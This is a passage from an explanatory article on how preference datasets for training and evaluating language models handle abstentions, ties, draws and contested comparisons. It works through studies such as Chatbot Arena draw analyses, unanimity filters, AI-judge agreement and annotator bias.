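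AI annotators may abstain less often than people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models similar choices with a coin-flip option, and the models used it much less often than people did. The image judge in *GenArena*, by contrast, declared too many ties. A builder who replaces human annotators with an AI model therefore can't assume that it will abstain on the same comparisons.

### Signs of hesitation in reading

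Annotators who cannot abstain may still show that they are unsure. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each pair, with no option to abstain.

Annotators who disagreed with each other were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which 17.7% of all annotators did. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. But annotators who returned to any part of the text after leaving it were more likely to agree. Rereading may be a sign of care, while switching between the responses suggests indecision.

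These results count against the idea that most disagreement comes from haste, since people who rushed should have read faster. They also suggest that response time could help interpret abstentions. "I do not know" after three seconds probably means something different from the same reply after two minutes. de Langis and colleagues could not test this because their study had no abstention button, and a 7% difference in reading speed is too small to classify any single reply.

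### What draws on Chatbot Arena depend on

The largest relevant datasets come from Chatbot Arena, although they record draws rather than abstentions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three Arena datasets, with 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 web searches and 30,000 conversations about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. These draws probably include both ties and "both are bad" votes, since the two together make up about the same share of votes on the site.

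Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues tested this by going through the votes in order and predicting each result from the ratings so far. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws, while still predicting them. Accuracy rose by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. For Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, it rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws.

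To find out what causes draws, researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where two models often give the same correct answer. The gap between the two models' own ratings made little difference. Only the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps had noticeably fewer draws, by 4% to 11%.

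Tang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Lee's finding that ties were almost twice as common between closely matched chatbots. Lee measured how closely matched the chatbots were by the margin in the votes for each pair, whereas Tang and colleagues used the difference in overall ratings. Combining ties with "both are bad" may also make the pattern harder to see, if people call ties on easy questions and reject both answers on hard ones.

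This is good evidence for dropping draws when ranking models. But if some questions produce more draws than others, dropping draws also changes the mix of questions. Suppose that 20% of questions are very easy, 35% of all votes are draws, and draws are 1.37 times as likely on the very easy questions as on the others. The very easy questions then make up 17% of the decisive votes. The change is modest, but it matters if the evaluator wants to know how often users will notice any difference between two chatbots.

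*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) is a clearer example of what dropping votes can hide. Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed since release. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, or about 14 points by mid-August. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change, with a margin of error of about two points over the whole period.

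This is nearly a direct test of whether such votes can be left out. Many votes that would have been decisive in January had become "both are bad" by August, yet the balance of the remaining decisive votes did not change. The lost votes must therefore have favored the stronger model about as often as the remaining ones. The test does not cover people who would have rejected both answers from the start. Also, the stronger model's share did fall in 2023, when there were few votes.

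An evaluator who ranks models can therefore leave out "both are bad" votes with some confidence. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does so and counts ties as half-wins. But the ranking would not show that users had become much less satisfied. Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute the rise in these votes to higher standards, because the same voters became harsher over time and newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. A "both are bad" vote from 2023 therefore reflects a lower standard than one cast a year later, so datasets should keep the date of each vote.

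### Collecting and reporting abstentions

Before any statistical analysis, the most useful remedy is to ask annotators why they abstained, for instance with separate buttons for "better in different ways" and "I don't know enough". Few people will admit to low effort, but a time stamp on each reply may help identify it.

Pay also affects whether workers abstain. *Double or Nothing* (2014) notes that workers who earn a fixed amount per completed task have a reason to answer even when they are unsure, and proposes payments that reward them for skipping those questions. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) points out that if "unsure" also earns a payment, the same budget buys fewer labels, so the option is worthwhile only if the remaining labels are better by enough to make up for the smaller number.

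Dataset builders should publish the abstention rate by topic and by annotator. If everyone abstains on contract law, the project needs different annotators. If one person abstains on 40% of comparisons and colleagues with similar tasks abstain on 5%, the cause is more likely to be that person's effort, caution or knowledge. Builders can also use these rates to estimate the probabilities for reweighting. The headline result should include abstentions, as in "A 39%, B 31%, no judgement 30%", because those figures are accurate whatever one assumes about the abstentions.

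If the agnostic range is too wide, extra information can narrow it. Manski gives an example with three doctors, whose incomplete records put a survival rate at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60% and 50% to 100%. If their patients have the same chance of survival, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so between 50% and 60%. An evaluator could likewise find where the ranges from several groups of annotators overlap, as long as the groups judge random samples of the same prompts and have similar tastes. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) narrows such ranges with predictions from language models, without assuming that the predictions are accurate substitutes for people. A preference model trained only on decisive comparisons would be risky to use for these predictions, because those are the comparisons that people found easiest to judge.

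The most direct solution is to send a random sample of the abstentions to experts. Suppose that experts judge 60 of the 300 abstentions in the worked example and prefer A in 18. The estimate for all 1,000 comparisons is then 48%, with a margin of error of about three points, so the range narrows from 39–69% to roughly 45–51%. With about 115 expert judgements and the same split, the evaluator could be fairly confident that B is ahead. The sample has to be random because experts who choose their own cases may skip the hard ones too. Expert judgements also reflect what experts prefer, which is the right standard for whether a contract clause is valid but may not be for whether an apology sounds sincere.

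## What training on agreed comparisons does to a model

Deleting contested comparisons changes how strong the remaining preferences look. The practice is still common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that has three annotators judge each pair and discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

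### Why unanimous labels exaggerate preferences

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and three people chosen at random judge the pair. All three pick A 34.3% of the time and all three pick B 2.7% of the time, so they are unanimous in 37% of cases, and 93% of those cases favor A. A model trained on unanimous pairs learns that A wins 93% of the time rather than 70%.

If p is the share of people who prefer A, then for n annotators

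P(A wins, given that all n agree) = pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

The odds of A winning are now (p / (1 − p))ⁿ instead of p / (1 − p). In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so

gap learned from unanimous pairs = n × log(p / (1 − p)) = n × true gap

In the example, the model learns a gap of 2.54 instead of 0.85. Majority voting among three people multiplies the gap by only about 1.5.

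| Share of people who prefer A | Chance that three annotators are unanimous | A's win rate under majority vote | A's win rate in unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| 80% | 52% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |

The filter also discards a lot of information. At 70%, a builder needs about eight votes for each unanimous label. Majority labels keep about two-thirds of the statistical information that the separate votes contain about the size of the gap, and unanimous labels keep about a third.

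The larger gap is closer to the truth if the 70% is each annotator's chance of finding a correct answer, but if it is the share of people who like A better, the model has learned something false about their preferences.

### When the size of the gap matters

If every pair has the same number of annotators, n, the filter multiplies all gaps by n and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. A developer who uses the preference model only to pick the best of several answers will pick the same one as without the filter. Dividing the scores by n would restore the true gaps. That correction doesn't work for HelpSteer2-Preference, because its builders collected three to five labels per pair and discarded outliers, so the factor varies from pair to pair.

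The size of the gap matters more in reinforcement learning. Developers usually balance the score against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting β to a third. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1. Fully trained on the true gap, it would give A 70% of the time, matching the population. With the tripled gap, it would give A 93% of the time and B, which 30% of people prefer, only 7% of the time. A developer who tunes β may cancel the effect without knowing it. Some methods, such as GRPO, also rescale the scores within each group of answers, which removes any constant factor.

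Training a model too hard to satisfy its preference model can make users engage with it less. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots for a social app, describes a version that the preference model favored over its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. When users tried it, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The developers blamed overfitting, not a unanimity filter, and now try to keep the preference model's win rate below 65%.

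Exaggerated gaps also mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities, for instance to decide which close comparisons to send for human review. A preference model that predicts the spread of opinion, such as the one in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, has a worse problem, because unanimous pairs contain no disagreement to learn from.

Keeping only unanimous comparisons can even reverse a preference. Suppose that on 15% of prompts, 90% of people prefer the longer answer, while on the rest, 60% prefer the shorter one. Shorter answers then get 52.5% of all votes. Five annotators are much more likely to be unanimous on the first kind of prompt, so the longer answer wins about 60% of the unanimous pairs. A model trained on those pairs that can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart will learn to favor longer answers.

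### An experiment with five ways of handling disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of handling disagreement on the same human data. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. An uncensored model wrote the responses, and was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy or to focus on empathy. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality, with an average of 3.1 raters for each of 1,761 responses.

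The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into comparisons between better-rated and worse-rated responses. They used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the data. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change from the original models. The label counts are estimates based on the number of responses and the overall rate of disagreement.

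| Treatment of disagreement | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives.

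The result for full consensus is weak evidence for that conclusion because the consensus dataset was so small. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, partly because "agree" and "strongly agree" counted as disagreement. A comparison needs two responses, and if each has a 15% chance of being kept, both are kept only about 2% of the time. DPO on so few comparisons would probably change a model very little, whatever the quality of the labels. The paper acknowledges that consensus leaves fewer examples, but it does not report how many or test a random sample of the same size.

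The three middle rows make a fairer comparison because each method gives one label per response. Averaging did much better than majority voting, which was barely better than using one rater's answer. With about three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This makes majority voting on a five-point scale much closer to picking a rater at random than it would be with only two possible answers.

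Averaging may also have worked well because it reduces noise from differences in how strictly people rate, which has little to do with minority views. Each participant rated five responses drawn at random from the whole set, so hardly anyone would have rated two responses to the same prompt. Most comparisons must therefore have used ratings from different people, and a difference in strictness could easily reverse the order of two responses. Keeping every rating also reduces this noise, because the errors partly cancel during training.

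GPT-4o-mini scored toxicity by its own standard, so a larger drop in its scores does not mean that a model reflects the participants' views more faithfully. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores on toxicity and emotional awareness 85% of the time. Training on all the emotional awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on one toxicity rating per response. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on any sensible ratings of these responses.

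A related experiment tested coarser scales. The full five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225, and a binary scale without neutral ratings by 0.198. Removing neutral ratings weakened the effect more (0.027) than merging "agree" with "strongly agree" did (0.017), although the first difference was statistically marginal. Neutral ratings are useful here because a neutral response can beat a toxic one and lose to a harmless one. But coarser scales also produce more pairs with equal ratings, which have no winner, so the amount of training data may again explain some of the difference.

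### Who gave the ratings

Ali and colleagues also found differences between groups. They write in their abstract that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, but this figure comes from a regression and refers to odds. If 50% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 45% of men did.

The other percentages are also differences in odds. Men had 21% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had 28% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for sensitivity, and 27% higher odds for emotional awareness. Black participants had 58% higher odds than White participants for sensitivity and 44% higher odds for emotional awareness. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher rating for helpfulness. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.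 The analysis found seven significant differences in 70 such tests. Chance alone would produce three or four, so the weaker ones may not be real.

To see whether these differences carry over to models, the researchers trained separate models on feedback from each group, using equal numbers of ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting (0.084). Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberal than with conservative feedback, and 0.046 higher with White participants' feedback than with Black participants'. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity in all six groups.

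Models trained on ratings from the groups that rated emotional awareness higher got lower scores for it from GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that generous raters distinguish less between good and bad responses. Another is that GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like the other groups do.

### Filtering with other preference models

Builders of very large datasets cannot ask several people about every pair, so some instead keep a comparison if its label matches what existing preference models predict.

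Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this method on 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million. They first had people verify a smaller set of labels using search engines and other tools, and trained a "gold" preference model on the results. They trained a second model on labels from AI judges that had been shown verified examples. In the large-scale stage, a pair could pass without new labelling if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the second model or the AI judges. They also tried adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed.

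To check the filter, people judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs.

| Models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two older models | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and second model | 86% | 92% |

Combining two older models worked no better than using the stronger one alone, probably because they made many of the same mistakes. The improvement came mainly from the human-verified training data. Even with the best filter, people disagreed with about one in seven of the labels it kept.

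The filter also improved the preference models trained on the data. In an early version of the project, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original data, 79.0 with filtered data and 83.0 with reversed pairs added. A version without human guidance scored 74.2. The gain from filtering can't be due to more data, because the filtered set was smaller than the original.

This is good evidence that filtering can remove wrong labels, but we can learn little from it about human disagreement. Liu and colleagues put all the comparisons with human labels into the first stage, so the labels in the large-scale stage came from AI models or automatic methods, and a wrong label from an AI judge differs from a minority vote among human annotators.

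In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a similar filter on human votes and came to distrust it. They built comparisons from online forums, counting the answer with more net upvotes as the winner. They then removed every pair in which an existing preference model scored the losing answer higher.

| Training data | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on questions with checkable answers | RewardBench |
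|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Quora, filtered | 62.2% | 62.9% | 85.4% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, filtered | 63.5% | 64.1% | 84.9% |

Filtering helped the Quora data a great deal but the StackExchange data only slightly, perhaps because StackExchange moderates its content more strictly. On both forums, the gain was smaller for predicting Arena votes than for recognizing correct answers. Using two strong preference models as a joint filter on a larger StackExchange sample added little.

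The researchers also trained models on the discarded StackExchange pairs. On RewardBench, the model trained on the pairs the filter rejected most strongly chose the right answer only 15.8% of the time. Reversing its choices would make it right 84.2% of the time, about as often as a model trained on kept pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained on filtered data learns the filter's preferences, and that apparent contradictions in forum votes should be read as genuine human preferences.

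The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. If forum votes were coin flips, the filter would keep the half that happened to match its preferences and discard the rest, and models trained on the two halves would learn opposite preferences equally well. The same pattern would appear whether the discarded votes were errors, jokes or sincere minority opinions. However, the model trained on the most strongly rejected pairs agreed with Arena voters only 37.3% of the time, so those forum votes also went against what other people tend to prefer, not just against the filter's preferences.

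### Which filters help, and for what purpose

Filtering has the best record when the aim is to recognize correct or clearly better answers and careful human checks guide the filter. The quality of those checks matters a lot. In one Skywork test, checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving annotators notes on what a good response needed raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. Each method used a different but similar set of comparisons, and models trained on those sets before the test differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance.

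There is much less evidence that agreement alone makes comparisons more useful for training. *WorldPM* groups StackExchange pairs by the difference in net votes between the two answers. Models trained on pairs with a difference of one or two votes averaged 70.3 across five benchmarks, and models trained on pairs with a difference of 11 or more averaged 70.7. Vote margins are a rough measure of agreement, because popular questions attract more votes, but a strong benefit from clear winners should still have shown up.

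If the aim is to predict ordinary users' choices, data from similar users may matter more than agreement among annotators. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of the popular public datasets. The one trained on 100,000 Arena comparisons predicted Arena votes best, at 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7 over all benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6 but predicted only 61.5% of Arena votes. However, the Arena model had the advantage of training and testing on votes from the same site, and the datasets differ in size.

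Builders can also filter out careless annotators instead of contested comparisons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranks users by how attentive they seem and trains on different shares of them, such as the top 80% or 60%. The best cut-off depends on how many users are careless, because a loose filter keeps careless votes and a strict one leaves too little data. This approach can preserve disagreement between attentive people if the measure of attentiveness doesn't simply give low scores to people with unusual preferences.

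No experiment here shows that a unanimity filter helps a model represent how people are divided, and the log-odds calculation suggests that it does harm. Separate votes or soft labels are safer for that purpose. A builder considering a filter can test it by training one model on the agreed comparisons and another on a random sample of the same size from the full dataset, for the same number of steps.

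## What evaluating on agreed comparisons does to the results

Dropping contested comparisons from a test set changes what the score measures. An evaluator who keeps only agreed comparisons learns how well a preference model or an AI judge (a language model that compares answers in place of people) handles clear cases. If c is the share of comparisons that are contested, then

score on all = (1 − c) × score on agreed + c × score on contested

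Suppose 40% of comparisons are contested. Judge X matches the majority on 90% of the agreed comparisons and 52% of the contested ones, while judge Y matches it on 86% and 64%. X leads by four points on agreed comparisons, but Y leads 77.2% to 74.8% over all comparisons. Y is therefore the better choice for judging ordinary traffic, though X is better for catching obvious failures.

Contested comparisons also lower the highest agreement score a judge can reach. If three of four annotators prefer answer A, a judge that picks A agrees with 75% of them, and no other verdict does better. A low score on contested comparisons is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the annotators agree with one another.

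Leaving out ties can raise measured agreement considerably. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI judges, compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 63% of the time. With only decisive votes, the figures were 85% and 81%. Part of the rise is due to chance, because random verdicts match a third of the time with three outcomes and half the time with two. After a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa, GPT-4's agreement still rises from 0.49 to 0.70. GPT-4 did about as well as a human expert either way, but the 85% applies only where both sides named a winner.

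### Agreement depends on the annotators

Whether annotators agree on a comparison depends on who judges it. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined whether other people would have chosen the same winner. The MultiPref dataset suits this question because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, so any "expert majority" depends on a tie-breaking rule about half the time. Jha avoided such rules in the main analysis by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% (about 265) on which the two groups chose opposite winners. A dataset labeled only by the experts and one labeled only by the crowdworkers would both have recorded those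 265 as unanimous, with opposite labels.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because comparisons on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. The table shows the results under different rules. Under "A, B, tie", when two annotators in a group differ, the group's label is whichever of their verdicts comes first in that list.

| Rule for split votes | Comparisons | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
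|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both groups unanimous) | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Every split is a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, B, tie | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% and the 9.2% come from the same 265 or so reversals, divided by 10,461 and 2,885 respectively. The reversals are the same because, if every split counts as a tie, the groups can name opposite winners only where both are unanimous. Quoting either figure without its denominator can make the disagreement look small or large.

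The reversals are less clearly due to a difference between experts and crowdworkers, since random error could also explain them. If all four annotators independently picked the wrong winner 18% of the time, which is consistent with the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an expert pair and a crowdworker pair that were each unanimous would still name opposite winners about 9% of the time. An analyst could check this in MultiPref by regrouping the four annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and seeing whether reversals become rarer.

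Jha's second dataset also points towards ordinary inconsistency. MT-Bench's authors and recruited experts both judged 292 of its items. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. These two groups of specialists therefore contradicted each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

Dropping contested comparisons also removes more than close matches. Jha divided the MultiPref comparisons into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models. The groups' labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons in the third with the smallest difference, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third with the largest. These rates may be inflated, because their average of about 50% fits only the last rule in the table, but they do not fall as the difference in quality grows.

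### Why rankings move less than labels

The six models Jha ranked had the same order under expert labels and crowd labels, as did the six models in MT-Bench. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. If 92 of a model's 1,000 results change, with 50 wins becoming losses and 42 losses becoming wins, its win rate falls by only 0.8 points. Reversals don't cancel when an evaluator checks an AI judge against the labels one at a time.

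Some of the difference between the groups remained after averaging. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the six MultiPref win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Random variation in a dataset of this size would produce a standard deviation of about one point, so the groups probably favor slightly different models.

Two neighboring models swap ranks if their win rates shift relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbors would be about 2.2 points apart and each pair would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance of at least one swap among the nine pairs would then be 86%. With twenty models, it would be above 99.9%. Most of these swaps would be between neighbors, so the leader could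 easily stay the same.

Jha puts too much trust in the exact probabilities. For six models, the formula gives 28.1% and repeatedly resampling the real comparisons gives 28.2%, which Jha treats as confirmation. But the match is probably a coincidence, because the formula assumes the models are evenly spaced, while the real gaps range from 0.8 to 11.1 points. With the real gaps, the formula gives about 60%, and the closest pair alone accounts for 38%. The general point still holds, because adding models to a leaderboard narrows the gaps between them.

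A tie-breaking rule can alter a ranking more than changing the annotators does. Under the rule "A, tie, B", four of the six models changed places. Annotators had chosen B 1.78 times as often as A, and this rule overrides many of the votes for B. Jha attributes the changes to that imbalance, since the reverse rule, "B, tie, A", left the ranking the same.

The choice of annotators also affects how good an AI judge appears. Jha had three openly available models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, in both orders. In the planned main analysis, which covers all the comparisons, the models agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, though two of the three gaps are compatible with no difference. Leaving out comparisons on which the judge contradicted itself when the order changed again made the result look stronger, with gaps of 6.9, 5.2 and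 3.7 points.

### The case for testing AI judges on agreed comparisons only

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on comparisons where annotators agree, because AI judges pick a winner even when annotators disagree. They had an AI judge compare response pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the prompt from the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard, and counted how often it picked a winner.

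| How annotators judged the pair | MultiPref: judge names a winner | HelpSteer2: judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferred different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Had strong preferences in both directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was as decisive about the most contested pairs as about those the annotators agreed on. This can be reasonable on a three-to-one split, where the judge may be picking the majority's answer. Zhang and colleagues worry more that it consistently favors certain kinds of response. When one response complied with a doubtful request and the other refused, the complying response won 68.4% of the time and lost 18.4%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 76.7% of the time, while one that flatly stated an inability to comply lost 70.7%. On ambiguous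 prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94. These results don't compare the judge's choices with the annotators' majority choices, so they can't show how far its preferences differ from most people's.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They used their rating-distribution model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance every time. In another six, one model asked for clarification instead of answering, and it lost in five of them.

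A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would want it to will lose points on divisive prompts because of its policy, not its ability. Dropping those prompts removes the penalty, but it also protects a chatbot that refuses too much. If annotators disagree about whether a medical question is safe to answer, a model that refuses all such questions loses nothing once the evaluator deletes them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest scoring divisive prompts separately, which avoids the penalty while keeping the refusals visible.

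### A benchmark built from clear preferences

Filtering can be hard to avoid in a field where experts rarely agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, so a benchmark built from those preferences could hardly distinguish an expert from random guessing.

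Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher reported strong confidence in the scores for both proposals after discussion, and those scores differed by at least two points. They also capped each proposal at ten comparisons, which cut the total from 166 to 92.

These rules don't require anyone else to agree with the label, so checking the labels against the other pair's scores can show whether the filter works. This check is better evidence than a kappa calculated after removing disagreement. For proposals written for the same prompt, strong confidence and discussion together raised agreement to 68%. For proposals written for different prompts, requiring a two-point difference raised agreement from 64% to 79%, but only 147 of 914 comparisons passed. Discussion without the confidence filter did not help, and agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53% to 49%.

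Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on the final benchmark at 77%, excluding ties. They could check 85 of the 92 comparisons, but had to sample scores that often came from two different researchers. Agreement was 83% on the 50 comparisons where one other researcher had scored both proposals. The same researchers' scores also helped to justify the filtering rules, so a new panel might agree somewhat less.

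The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%, 17 points below the researchers, on proposals that at least one expert thought clearly differed. Fable 5 matched 64% of the 63 labels that the other pair mostly supported and 56% of the 16 that the pair mostly opposed, but 16 comparisons are too few to show whether the model does worse on contested cases.

### Letting annotators accept more than one answer

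An evaluator can also keep the unclear cases and change what raters are asked to do. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied ratings for which more than one answer is reasonable, which they call indeterminacy. They compared forced choice with a "response set", where the rater selects every answer that seems reasonable.

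Suppose 100 people rate whether a reply is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If 10 of those 40 say "yes" when forced to choose, the reply gets 40% "yes" votes. An AI judge with exactly the same opinions would give it 70% if it said "yes" whenever it accepted either answer, and would look inaccurate. Another judge could match the 40% without ever treating both answers as reasonable.

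Guerdan and colleagues gave eight commercial language models 11 rating tasks, on qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The models did the tasks in two formats, one that forced a single answer and one that let them select every answer they found acceptable. They resolved unclear cases very differently. When a model forced to choose rated a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the model.

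These differences affected which judge looked best. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first for fluency on one measure of agreement with forced human ratings, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine models and reports that judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

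The human ratings in this experiment were partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions, based on how the AI judges behaved, about which other answers people would have accepted. The experiment shows that forced choice can cause judges to be ranked in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with real raters.

Their preferred remedy is to add a clearly defined "Maybe" or "Tie" option for raters to use when both answers are reasonable. Evaluators who already have forced choices can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small sample. In the simulations, having both for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. This is a reason to offer a tie option when collecting test data, even if the builder leaves it out when collecting training data.

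### What an evaluation report should state

Evaluators should report how many ties, abstentions and contested comparisons they dropped, counting each separately, and the rule they used for ties and split votes. The half-vote rule or discarding those comparisons may be enough to rank two chatbots, but Jha's table shows that a rule for split votes can change a ranking of six chatbots.

The report should describe who the annotators were, how the evaluator recruited them and how many judged each comparison. Publishing each person's labels lets others apply a different rule. Jha could not use two of the four datasets considered, because one had a single participant per conversation and the other gave only combined scores.

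Evaluations should report results for agreed comparisons, contested comparisons and the whole set, next to the annotators' rate of agreement on each. If judge X were tested on 1,000 comparisons, its entry would read "90% on 600 agreed comparisons, 52% on 400 contested, 74.8% overall". A reader who needs a judge for ordinary traffic could then see that judge Y is the better choice.

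## How the biases of individual annotators are reduced

Labels that identify the annotator also let a builder look for personal habits and correct them. Pairwise comparison removes one habit without any correction. If a generous annotator adds the same amount g to every score, that amount cancels:

(r_A + g) − (r_B + g) = r_A − r_B

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings and comparisons from the same people. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, each rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings. The specialists' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although all had studied reference paintings for the score levels beforehand.

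The experts also agreed more on the ranking of the paintings when they compared them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. One likely reason is that a five-point scale leaves many paintings tied, whereas each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. Differences in generosity do not explain the gap, because W uses each expert's own ranking, and adding a constant to every score does not change a ranking. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, compared with 7 for the ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalized the number of judgements.

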